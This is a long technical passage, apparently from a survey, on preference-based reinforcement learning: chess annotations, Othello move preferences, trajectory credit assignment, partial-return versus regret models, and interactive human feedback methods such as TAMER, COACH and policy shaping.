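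Chess commentators grade moves with six standard symbols, from !! for a very good move through !, !?, ?! and ? to ?? for a blunder. They also use standard symbols to grade positions on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for White through equality to a decisive advantage for Black, with a separate symbol for unclear positions.

A move symbol only compares a move with its alternatives, so a good move doesn't necessarily lead to a good position. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Black made a mistake on move 12. The annotator discussed three alternatives to Black's next move and marked one as dubious, one as a mistake and one as a blunder. The dubious move was the best of the three, but White still had the upper hand at the end of that line. The blunder left White with a decisive advantage.

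Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012), in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, turned such symbols into training data. They used a commercial database of more than five million games, of which 86,767 had annotations. At first they used only the move symbols. They recorded a preference between two positions whenever an annotator had given different grades to the moves that led to them from the same starting position, which gave about 190,000 preferences. They described each position by the 16 features that the chess program Cuckoo uses to score positions, fitted new weights with a ranking support vector machine, and put the weights back into the program.

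The new versions played several hundred Elo points below the original, which reached 2,966, but clearly better than a version with random weights, which reached 2,332. A lead of 100 points means winning about five games in eight. More data generally made the program stronger, so the annotations contained useful information. The learned scores predicted which of two positions an annotator preferred almost as well as Cuckoo's own scores (65.1% correct against 66.2%), even though the program played much worse with them.

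The follow-up study, *On Learning from Game Annotations* (2015), added the position symbols, and *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017) reports the experiments in detail. Position symbols produced far more preferences (5.05 million) because an algorithm can compare any two graded positions in a game. Wirth compared positions only within the same game, since one annotator may call an advantage decisive that another would call moderate.

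The position a symbol described was not always obvious. Annotators often add the moves they expect to follow, and the symbol may describe the position after those moves. Attaching the symbol to that final position worked best on average.

Training on position preferences produced much stronger play than training on move preferences, and combining the two brought no further improvement. This doesn't show that one position judgement is more useful than one move judgement, because even a tenth of the games supplied about 500,000 position preferences, more than twice the total number of move preferences. Adding more games made little difference, and the program was still weaker than the original.

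The learned weights suggested one reason. Relative to the original weights, the weight for material was only 0.13, while the weight for threatened pieces was 2.84. Wirth attributes this to annotators commenting on interesting positions. They have little reason to comment when a player has lost a queen for nothing, since that player is obviously losing, so the annotated positions in which one side is a queen down are often brilliant sacrifices. An algorithm trained only on these examples will learn to give queens little weight.

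To correct this, Wirth took positions that annotators had marked as decisive, removed another piece from the losing side, and added the result as an even worse position. The weight for material rose to 0.34 and the program played better. Adding the final positions of games that ended in resignation did not help.

Wirth also checked how often the annotators' preferences matched the order given by Cuckoo's original scores. The match depended on how far apart the two verdicts were. For positions with a decisive advantage for White, the figures were:

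| Compared with a position that the annotator gave as | Agreement with Cuckoo |
|---|---|
| Moderate advantage for White | 68.6% |
| Slight advantage for White | 74.5% |
| Slight advantage for Black | 76.5% |
| Moderate advantage for Black | 78.2% |
| Decisive advantage for Black | 82.8% |

Agreement was only 60.6% when one position slightly favored White and the other slightly favored Black. The Bradley–Terry model assumes roughly this pattern, with more errors between options of similar value. A loss based on the logistic function, which builds in that assumption, produced a substantially stronger program than the hinge loss, but it was still weaker than the original.

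Wirth concluded that errors in the annotations were the main obstacle. With every preference that contradicted Cuckoo's scores removed, the algorithm recovered the original scoring function, even from a random tenth of the remaining data. But this filter treats Cuckoo's scores as correct, so the experiment can't show whether the annotator or Cuckoo was wrong where they disagreed. A grandmaster may have seen a combination several moves deep that a score for a single position doesn't reflect.

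### Preferences inferred from play

Most games have no annotations, but every recorded move shows what the player chose and what they passed over. In *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, Runarsson and Lucas (2014) used 1,000 French league games for training and another 1,000 for testing. For each move, they treated the resulting board as better than every other board the player could have reached. They fitted linear scores with a required lead of 1, as above, and played by one-step lookahead.

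They compared this method with three others trained on the same games. One learned to predict the final result from each position, one sorted boards into chosen and rejected, and one fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which each feature of a board contributed to the board's strength. Learning from pairs predicted experts' moves best and played best, and it produced one of the strongest known Othello programs that look only one move ahead.

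The result depended on how the data represented the two players. Black and White have opposite goals, so one option is to let Black maximise the score and White minimise it. The other is to swap the colours whenever White is to move, so that the player to move is always Black. The best results came from swapping the colours.

Treating every rejected move as worse is a strong assumption, because two moves may be equally good, and different players choose differently in the same position. Runarsson and Lucas tried removing positions in which simulated games did not show the chosen move to be significantly better than the next best one, but this did not improve the predictions. Their comparisons are action preferences in another form, since both boards in a pair are always one move away from the same position. Such comparisons are enough for a one-step lookahead, but they give no direct evidence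 about how boards from different games compare.

Preferences can also come from the order of states in time. Wirth and colleagues describe work on a robot that had to follow another robot by sight. The researchers assumed that the follower drifts off course over time, so their algorithm treated earlier states as better than later ones and needed no evaluator.

### Planning paths over rough ground

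The board-game studies relied on long-term judgements, but according to Wirth and colleagues, the system in *An Optimization Approach to Rough Terrain Locomotion* (Zucker, Bagnell and colleagues, 2010) learned from immediate state preferences. It was built for a legged robot that has to plan a series of footholds and the body movements to reach them. A ranking support vector machine fitted a score to an initial set of preferences, and a planner searched for the path with the best total score. The expert could then choose any state on that path and add preferences about it.

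Adding up the scores gives the missing trade-off between states, assuming the fitted gaps have the right size. The scores can also carry over to new terrain. If the way from Right to Goal were blocked, the long-term value of Right would drop from 5 to 0 and the evaluator's old judgement would be wrong, but the rewards on arrival would stay the same. Wirth and colleagues make this point about immediate scores in general, and add that such scores are often simpler to learn because they don't depend on the dynamics.

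The planner does need an accurate model of the dynamics, and it may exploit small errors in that model to find paths that the real robot cannot follow. Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion*, report that their approach guided LittleDog, a four-legged robot, over a variety of rough terrain. The robot also replanned its route in real time and used reflexes and feedback control, so its success does not show how much the learned scores contributed.

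### Images judged by AI models

A photograph or rendered frame can represent a state, so an AI model can act as the evaluator. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun et al., 2024) used vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The model received a written description of the goal, such as folding a cloth, and two images from the agent's recent behaviour, and chose the image closer to the goal. If the model answered that there was no clear difference, the algorithm discarded the pair. The algorithm then used the Bradley–Terry model to train a reward function for single images from the remaining answers.

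The models answered more accurately when the two images showed a larger difference in progress towards the goal. Similarly, the chess annotators agreed with Cuckoo more often in clear-cut cases. The lower accuracy on similar images matters most late in training, when the agent's attempts begin to look alike.

A single image also doesn't show speed, so a balancing pole and one about to swing past the top can look identical. Closeness to the goal can mislead as well. In mountain car, an evaluator who prefers whichever image shows the car nearer the flag would mark backing up as a mistake, even though the car has to back up to reach the flag.

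## Comparing trajectories and assigning credit to their steps

A trajectory preference, written τ₁ ≻ τ₂, is a judgement that trajectory τ₁ is better than trajectory τ₂. The notation is the same for segments. Trajectory preferences were already the most widely used form of preference in 2017, mainly because they are easier to give than preferences between actions or states. Wirth and colleagues point out that the evaluator can judge what happened instead of predicting what will happen. Someone who watches two recordings of a robot arm can see that the arm moved straight to the cup in one and jerked about in the other, even without knowing how it works.

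The algorithm then has the harder job, known as the credit assignment problem. It learns which recording is better, but to improve the policy it must also work out which steps made that recording better.

### Rewriting action and state preferences

Action and state preferences are special cases of trajectory preferences if a trajectory can consist of a single step. The action preference a ≻ₛ b becomes

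(s, a) ≻ (s, b)

The state preference s₁ ≻ s₂ becomes a set of trajectory preferences, one for each action b available in s₂:

(s₁, a*) ≻ (s₂, b)

Here a* is the best action in s₁. In the small environment from the first section, preferring Right over Left therefore becomes preferring "from Right, go to Goal" over "from Left, go to End".

The rewriting preserves the preference order but can lose the reason for it. An evaluator who thinks ahead prefers moving right from Start because that leads toward Goal, but the one-step trajectory ends before Goal. An algorithm that only sums the rewards within the trajectory would have to infer that moving to Right earns more reward than moving to Left.

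Another problem is that when two trajectories start in different states, a preference between them may reflect the starting states, the policies or both. Suppose one agent starts in Right and goes to Goal, while another starts in Left and goes to End. Most people would prefer the first trajectory, but both agents did the best they could from where they started. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm in 2017 that could deal with this problem, and most methods compared trajectories with the same starting state. Short clips cut from longer recordings rarely start in the same state, so the problem became more important as clips replaced whole trajectories.

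### Scoring whole trajectories or single steps

An algorithm can avoid credit assignment by scoring the trajectory as a whole. The score can be a weighted sum of features, as for states, but the features describe the entire trajectory. For example, Akrour and colleagues grouped similar states into clusters and used the fraction of a trajectory's states that fell into each cluster. This approach relies on the features capturing what the evaluator cares about. These fractions leave out the order of events, so a robot that lifts a cup from the floor to the table can get the same score as one that does the reverse. The score also doesn't rate individual actions, so the algorithm has to search among whole policies and cannot use reinforcement learning methods that need a reward at each step.

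Most later methods assume instead that the score is a sum over steps:

U(τ) = U(s₀, a₀) + U(s₁, a₁) + U(s₂, a₂) + …

This makes U(s, a) a learned reward function. The assumption is that the value of a step depends only on the current state and action, as the agent represents them. Wirth and colleagues note that this assumption fails if the evaluator knows more about the state than the policy does. For example, a person might object to a robot opening a door before it has checked the corridor. If the robot's state doesn't record whether it has checked, no score for that single step can express the objection.

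Even when the assumption holds, the comparisons may not determine the step scores. Suppose an evaluator prefers Start, Right, Goal to Start, Left, End. The algorithm can fit this preference by giving 0 to the move to Right and 5 to the move to Goal, or the reverse. With the reversed scores, an agent in Right would have no reason to choose Goal over Dead end. Comparing Start, Right, Goal with Start, Right, Dead end would show which last move should score higher, because the two trajectories differ only in that move.

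In larger problems, the algorithm has to rely on similarities between steps. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) observed that the usual neural network scores each step independently and does not explicitly learn where actions lead. They trained part of the network to also predict the next state, using all of the agent's experience, not only the labelled segments.

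They added two versions of this to PEBBLE, an existing preference-based method, and gave it 50 comparisons from a simulated evaluator. On a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, performance rose from 38% of the level reached by training on the true reward to between 65% and 83%, depending on the version. On a similar task with a two-legged robot, it rose from 21% to between 62% and 66%. But one version failed completely on both robot-arm tasks, so the benefit depends on how the network learns to predict.

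*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the sum but multiplies each step's reward by a weight, which is larger for steps that match expert behaviour. This narrows down the possible explanations of a preference, but it requires an expert's guidance in addition to the comparisons.

### Finding preferences at shared states

In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz proposed a way to turn one trajectory preference into several action preferences. Their method, every-visit preference Monte Carlo, looks for states that both trajectories visited but where the agent took different actions. To create such states, the agent follows its current policy until it reaches a state it has already visited in the same round and then tries another action there.

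Suppose two trajectories share K such states. The method assumes that the reason for the preference lies in these states and that the agent acts optimally everywhere else. It also assumes that a trajectory's chance of being preferred equals the fraction of shared states in which it took the better action. If each action was equally likely to be the better one before the comparison, then afterwards the probability that the preferred trajectory took the better action in any given shared state is

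(K + 1) / (2K)

With one shared state, the probability is 1, so the algorithm gives that state all the credit. With two it is 0.75, and with ten it is 0.55, which is barely better than chance. In practice the agent doesn't have the optimal policy, so it uses its current best estimate in the other states. Early in training, some of the credit will go to the wrong actions as a result.

Another version of the method assumes that every step of a trajectory earns about the same reward, so the share of the return earned after a shared state depends only on the length of that part. Suppose rewards are positive and undiscounted, and the preferred trajectory has 80 of its 100 steps left after the shared state, while the other has 20 of its 50 left. The preferred trajectory then earns about 80% of its return after that state, and the other earns about 40%. Since the preferred trajectory also has the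 higher return, its remaining part must be worth at least about twice as much as the other's.

Wirth tested both versions on three tasks: balancing a pole, mountain car and acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing itself up. A simulated evaluator compared the returns. The version that assumes equal rewards learned all three tasks with a single comparison per round. The probabilistic version needed 15 comparisons per round for the pole and 45 for acrobot, but only one for mountain car. Preference-based approximate policy iteration, which learns only from the first action of each roll-out, would have needed at least 300 per round. On the pole and mountain car, the comparisons that the new method needed to learn the task were enough for only one round of approximate policy iteration.

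These tasks suit the assumption of equal rewards, since each gives the same reward or penalty at every step. Wirth therefore also varied the step penalties in a five-by-five grid and measured how much worse the learned policy was than one trained directly on the penalties:

| Average penalty | Standard deviation | Loss in return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 10.2% |
| 10 | 3.33 | 16.4% |
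| 50 | 5 | 4.3% |
| 50 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 16.66 | 17.1% |

The loss grows gradually, mainly with the size of the variation relative to the average. A task with a few very important steps would violate the assumption much more than any of these.

An algorithm that received numeric rewards still needed fewer trajectories to learn, especially on the pole task. Telling the preference method how much better each trajectory was helped only a little. Wirth concluded that the main disadvantage was probably the lack of feedback on individual steps rather than the lack of numbers. The method also needs trajectories to visit exactly the same state, which almost never happens when states are continuous.

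### Rewards that depend on history

If a robot should check the corridor before opening a door, its reward for opening the door must depend on whether it checked first. Preference Transformer (Kim et al., 2023) learns rewards that depend on earlier steps, using a transformer, a neural network that can relate different parts of a sequence.

This still assumes that the relevant history is inside the segment. If the robot checked the corridor before the segment began, the evaluator can't see the check and the network doesn't receive it as input. The policy may also need memory, because the same action in the same state can now earn different rewards depending on what happened earlier.

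*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) compared Preference Transformer with several other existing methods on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Preference Transformer had the highest average success rate among them, but its lead with 500 comparisons was only about three percentage points. The methods also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much using the history contributed.

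### Partial return and segment regret

All these methods need an assumption about why an evaluator prefers one segment to another. They usually assume that the preference depends on the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into a probability. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued that people also consider where a segment starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because the scrape carries a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second.

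Knox and colleagues proposed segment regret instead. Let V*(s) be the return that optimal behaviour would achieve from state s. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment σ is

regret(σ) = V*(first state) − (partial return of σ + V*(last state))

A segment's regret is the amount of return lost through the agent's choices. It is 0 if every action in the segment is optimal and positive otherwise. The predicted probability of preferring segment σ₁ to segment σ₂ is the logistic function of regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁).

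For the two possible moves from Start, where V* is 5, the calculation is as follows:

| Move | Partial return | V* of the next state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0 | 5 − (2 + 0) = 3 |
| Right | 0 | 5 | 5 − (0 + 5) = 0 |

Under the partial-return model, Left leads by 2, so the evaluator chooses it with 88% probability. Under the regret model, Right leads by 3, so the evaluator chooses it with 95% probability. If the evaluator sees the complete trajectories instead, Right's trajectory (Start, Right, Goal) beats Left's (Start, Left, End) by 3 under both models. More generally, the models agree on complete trajectories from the same starting state when the environment is deterministic.

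Regret also offers one way to handle different starting states. Going from Right to Goal and going from Left to End both have a regret of 0, since neither agent could have done better. The regret model therefore predicts that an evaluator will choose either with equal probability, while the partial-return model predicts a strong preference for the one that reaches Goal. Experiments would be needed to show whether real evaluators ignore the reward of 5 in this way.

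When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues use expected values, and the regret becomes

regret(σ) = Σ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ))

which is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it also has a positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

### What the comparisons can reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked whether unlimited comparisons would be enough to find the optimal policies, assuming the evaluator follows the model in question. They proved that the comparisons are always enough under the regret model, but found three situations in which they may not be enough under the partial return model.

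If an evaluator never makes mistakes, comparing trajectories reveals only the order of the outcomes, which, as with state preferences, isn't enough to determine whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a risky action earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability, and a safe one earns 0. The evaluator gives the same answers whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action has the higher expected reward only when the prize is 11. An evaluator who makes mistakes would provide more information, because the error rate depends on the size of the difference in reward.

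Another problem arises when episodes can have different lengths. Comparisons leave undetermined a constant added to every step's reward, and this constant can then change the best policy. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes each step worth 1, and the best policy is then to never reach the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers often give all episodes the same length.

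Finally, the partial return of a single-step segment doesn't depend on the discount factor, so comparisons of such segments can't show how much the evaluator values future rewards.

### The study with human evaluators

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues designed a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They lost 1 or 2 points per step, depending on the road surface, and the grid also had coins and roadblocks. Participants recruited online learned the rules, played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

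They measured how well each model predicted preferences it had not been fitted to, using the cross-entropy loss:

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model did better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. A loss of 0.57 is roughly what a model would get if it gave every recorded answer a probability of 57%, and a loss of 0.62 corresponds to about 54%. A separate test supports the idea behind regret more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment where the agent's prospects had improved more.

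Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from these preferences. With at least a tenth of the data (about 180 preferences), both models led to nearly optimal policies. With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. The researchers had also collected an additional batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return model's results. Without that batch, the partial-return model produced policies worse than acting at random.

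The participants knew the rewards and had practised the task, which may have made prospects easier to judge. However, the researchers had chosen a game in which bad moves are easy to spot but the best route is usually hard to work out, so the conditions did not entirely favour regret. The game also involved no chance, so the study couldn't test whether people would credit a good decision that had an unlucky outcome.

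### Replies to the regret model

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The algorithm would then fit optimal advantages and treat them as rewards. In the example, it would learn rewards of −3 for Left and 0 for Right.

Using the advantage as a reward need not be harmful. When actions have certain outcomes, the advantage equals the reward plus the change in V*, and Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent could also skip planning and take the action with the highest advantage in each state. But this only works if the fit is accurate, and when episodes vary in length, the undetermined constant in the learned reward can still ruin the policy. The result may help explain why methods based on partial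 return often work even if people don't judge trajectories that way. Contrastive preference learning, which fits a policy directly, uses the regret model from the start.

Partial return also remains easier to use, because the regret model needs optimal values for every reward function the algorithm considers during fitting. Knox and colleagues had to approximate these values. They suspected that people could judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training and the interface. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up this idea and considers influencing evaluators to follow a chosen model, instead of only looking for the model that fits them best.

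As with action preferences, evaluators may not know what optimal behaviour would achieve. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) instead assumes that they estimate how the policy they are watching will continue. A segment's score is then the sum of the rewards before its last step, plus the estimated value of taking the last action and then following that policy, both discounted as usual.

For a single move from Start, Left is again worth 2 and Right 5p, where p is the current policy's chance of going on to Goal. With a very bad policy (p = 0), the evaluator chooses Left 88% of the time, as in the partial return model. With a very good policy (p = 1), the evaluator chooses Right 95% of the time, as in the regret model. The model doesn't remove the value of the starting state from an individual comparison, but Assmus and colleagues prove that comparisons of randomly sampled segments still indicate,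 on average, which way to change the policy.

They also derive a trade-off in the length of segments. If an evaluator watches N steps in total, split into segments of L steps, the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν

with probability 1 − δ, assuming rewards between 0 and 1. Here ν is the largest possible error in the evaluator's estimate of the future. Short segments make the second term large, because the judgement depends heavily on that estimate. Long segments increase the first term, because the same viewing time covers fewer of them.

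In an experiment with a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with the total number of steps the evaluator watched, as the formula suggests. But the evaluator was a program that knew what happened after each segment and answered every question 50 times, which let the algorithm estimate the size of each difference. People would rarely have the patience to answer each question that many times.

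### Training on segments and scoring single steps

Whichever model an algorithm uses, it usually fits the sum of the scores over a segment and then uses the scores of single steps to improve the policy. Taranovic and colleagues argue that this mismatch is a major source of error. The loss depends only on the sum, so the individual scores can be badly wrong without increasing it.

Their method, PAWS, uses only the totals. It fits an advantage function A to the comparisons and adds up its values over each segment. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions by maximising

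Σ exp(A(τ) / λ) log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over every step of every segment τ. All the steps in a segment have the same weight, which depends on the segment's total. With λ = 1, a segment with a total of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a total of 0. The constant λ controls how strongly the policy concentrates on the best segments, and the algorithm sets it so that the weights are equivalent to using a chosen fraction of the data.

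Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or inserting a peg. The data came from four policies of different quality, and a simulated evaluator compared segments of 64 steps. The average success rates were:

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without preferences | 46.2% | 57.3% |
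| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL, which uses fitted advantages of single steps | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS with a simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |
| PAWS with a transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |

With 50 comparisons, PAWS has only a very small advantage over Preference Transformer. PAWS also did best on four simulated locomotion tasks, although which of its two versions did better varied by task.

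Two further tests showed that the totals were more useful than the individual scores. The first, a more direct test of the argument, kept the fitted advantage function but weighted each step by its own score. With 500 comparisons, the success rate fell from 78% to 67% for the simple network and to 63% for the transformer. The second fitted the transformer to 64-step segments and then used shorter pieces to update the policy. Success fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

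Ten people also provided 50 comparisons each for two of the tasks. In the door-opening task, PAWS succeeded in 82% to 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer. In the button-pressing task, PAWS succeeded in 56% to 57% of attempts and Preference Transformer in 55%, a difference well within the margin of error.

PAWS mostly avoids the credit assignment problem, since it gives a bad action in a good segment as much weight as the actions around it. This matters little if a segment is good or bad throughout, which was usually true in the experiments because each segment came from a single policy. The simulated evaluator also judged segments by the actions' advantages, the same quantity that PAWS fits. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to work better when action quality varies a lot within each segment.

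## Judging a single action as good or bad

An evaluator can also judge a single action without comparing it to another. Someone watching a robot might press one key when it does well and another when it does badly, and the algorithm records each press as a number, such as +1 or −1. People use the same format to judge longer pieces of behaviour, such as a whole segment, a reasoning step or a language model's complete answer. With single actions, the agent can learn while the evaluator watches, without anyone replaying two clips. However, the evaluator has to react quickly, and the algorithm needs an assumption about what approval means.

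One option is to turn the labels into preferences by ranking every approved action above every disapproved one. Two approved and three disapproved actions in the same state give six preferences, though none between the two approved actions. Comparing labels from different states is riskier. In the small environment from the first section, an evaluator might approve of going from Left to End, because it is the only move available from Left, and disapprove of going from Right to Dead end. The approved move has the lower segment regret (0 against 5), but both moves earn 0 reward, so an algorithm would be wrong to infer from the ranking that the approved move earns more.

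### Three readings of the same signal

Other algorithms use the labels directly. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes interpretation as one of the main challenges of this kind of feedback, and TAMER, COACH and policy shaping each interpret it differently.

TAMER treats feedback as a score to predict. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, fit a function Ĥ(s, a) to the evaluator's feedback h. If Ĥ is a weighted sum of features φ(s, a), each piece of feedback changes the weights w as follows:

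w ← w + α (h − Ĥ(s, a)) φ(s, a)

Here α is a small positive step size. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted score, ignoring any feedback that later actions might receive. Knox and Stone reasoned that a person who approves of an action has already considered its long-term effects. Adding up approval over time would also encourage the agent to go in loops, as in the bicycle example. If the evaluator gives no feedback, the algorithm makes no update, because the evaluator may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied.

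Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and the agents cleared an average of 66 lines by their third game. A method that learned from the game's own rewards cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that searched directly among policies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In mountain car, TAMER agents trained by 19 people also learned faster at first than a standard algorithm, which caught up after about five episodes.

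COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage over the current policy's average behaviour in that state. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, change the policy itself:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Each update changes the policy parameters θ in proportion to f ∇ log π(a | s), where f is the feedback and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that increases the probability of action a fastest. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. If f equals the advantage on average, this is an ordinary policy-gradient update, and the policy converges to a local optimum. Adding a term to f that depends only on the state does not change the average update.

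Policy shaping treats feedback as evidence that the action is optimal. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, assume that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that it is optimal is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, an action with one more approval than disapprovals has an 80% probability of being optimal, and an action with two more has a 94% probability. If each state has only one optimal action, the labels on the other actions matter too, and the probability of choosing a becomes proportional to (C / (1 − C))^Δ. The algorithm multiplies this by the probability that a is optimal given the rewards the agent has received, so this form of policy shaping still uses a reward function.

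### When praise fades

The three readings lead to different behaviour if an evaluator gives less praise as the agent improves. Suppose the agent at Start has a third action, Wait, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. Left is worth 2 and Right is worth 5, assuming the agent goes on to Goal. If the evaluator's feedback equals the advantage, it changes with the agent's habits:

| Agent's usual behaviour | Average return | Feedback for Left | Feedback for Right |
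|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | +2 | +5 |
| Goes right 80% of the time, otherwise waits | 4 | −2 | +1 |
| Goes right | 5 | −3 | 0 |

Suppose the agent tries Left and Right while it is still mostly waiting, and later receives only +1 for Right. TAMER lowers its prediction for Right from 5 towards 1. Once the prediction drops below 2, the agent switches to Left, which still has its old score of 2. It will return to Right if the evaluator is still there to disapprove of Left, but otherwise it will not.

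COACH makes Right more likely after any positive feedback, but by a smaller step for +1 than for +5. Policy shaping uses only the sign of the feedback. With C = 0.8, two approvals of Right and one of Left give probabilities of 76% for Right, 19% for Left and 5% for Wait. Each further approval of Right multiplies its odds against Left by four. The early approval of Left still skews the probabilities a little, because the algorithm treats it as evidence that Left is optimal, when the evaluator meant only that Left was better than waiting.

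MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many rapid rewards to train a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. A single reward for doing so lowered the predicted score for staying, and the robot moved forward.

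COACH learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined separately trained parts. One of the researchers gave the feedback and deliberately reduced praise over time, so the comparison favoured COACH. However, TAMER's unlearning of behaviours as praise fades follows directly from its update rule.

### Whether people judge relative to the current policy

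Evaluators often give less feedback as training goes on, possibly because they get tired. To separate fatigue from the effect of the learner's performance, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants learned in advance that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50.

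The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed. In the first two episodes it crossed the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third episode every dog took the detour. The ratings of its first step in that episode were:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

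People tended to approve of the step when it was an improvement and disapprove of the identical step otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from both other groups, which is hard to explain by fatigue after three short episodes. But the ratings do not closely match the advantage. If they did, a dog that had always taken the detour would have received about 0, and the "good" dog would have received the lowest rating. The participants may have compared the step with both the dog's past behaviour and the best route.

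*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) was the first paper to test policy shaping with people. Griffith and colleagues had used only a simulated evaluator, on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. Their method clearly beat three alternatives when every action received a correct label, but in Pac-Man it did no better than learning without feedback when only a tenth of the actions received one.

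Cederborg and colleagues recruited 26 people to label recorded Pac-Man games. The participants gave no label about 30% of the time, so the study also varied what they were told about silence. These are the agent's average scores over 1,000 games of training on two boards:

| Source of labels | Smaller effect board | Larger effect board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated evaluator | 444 | 372 |
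| People, not told how the agent treats silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The simulated evaluator labeled departures from a single winning policy as bad, while people accepted several ways to win, which may explain why people's labels were more useful. The special instructions always came after the open-ended round, so practice or boredom could have affected those results. Because the games were recordings, the study could not show how labels change when the agent learns from them.

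*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reports more recent evidence from 50 people who rated agents continuously for five or ten minutes in each of three video games. The same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical clips from different times. Changing standards could cause this, but so could lapses of attention.

The method compares only clips from the same five seconds because the evaluator's standard has little time to change in that span. Ten rated clips give 45 pairs, and a difference of less than 5% of the rating range counts as a tie. The algorithm fits a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs and uses the model's scores to continue training after the person leaves.

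With the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, this worked better in all three games than predicting the raw ratings. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the game where the agent searches for treasure. Combining the votes of models fitted to different people worked better in both groups. The short window can correct for slow changes in an evaluator's standards, but not for an evaluator who is careless throughout.

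### Crediting delayed reactions

A person needs at least 0.2 seconds to react, and a fast agent may have taken several more actions by then. Knox and Stone assume that each piece of feedback refers to one recent action and choose a probability distribution for the delay. An action's share of the credit is the probability, under that distribution, that the person was reacting to a moment during that action.

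In mountain car, each action lasted about 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If feedback arrives just as an action ends, the credit is:

| Time before the feedback | Share of credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 37.5% |

TAMER adds up the features of these actions, weighted by their credit, before updating its prediction.

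COACH instead shifts all feedback back by a fixed delay, which was six steps or 0.2 seconds on the TurtleBot. It then spreads the feedback over earlier actions with an eligibility trace, a running sum of past update directions:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s)

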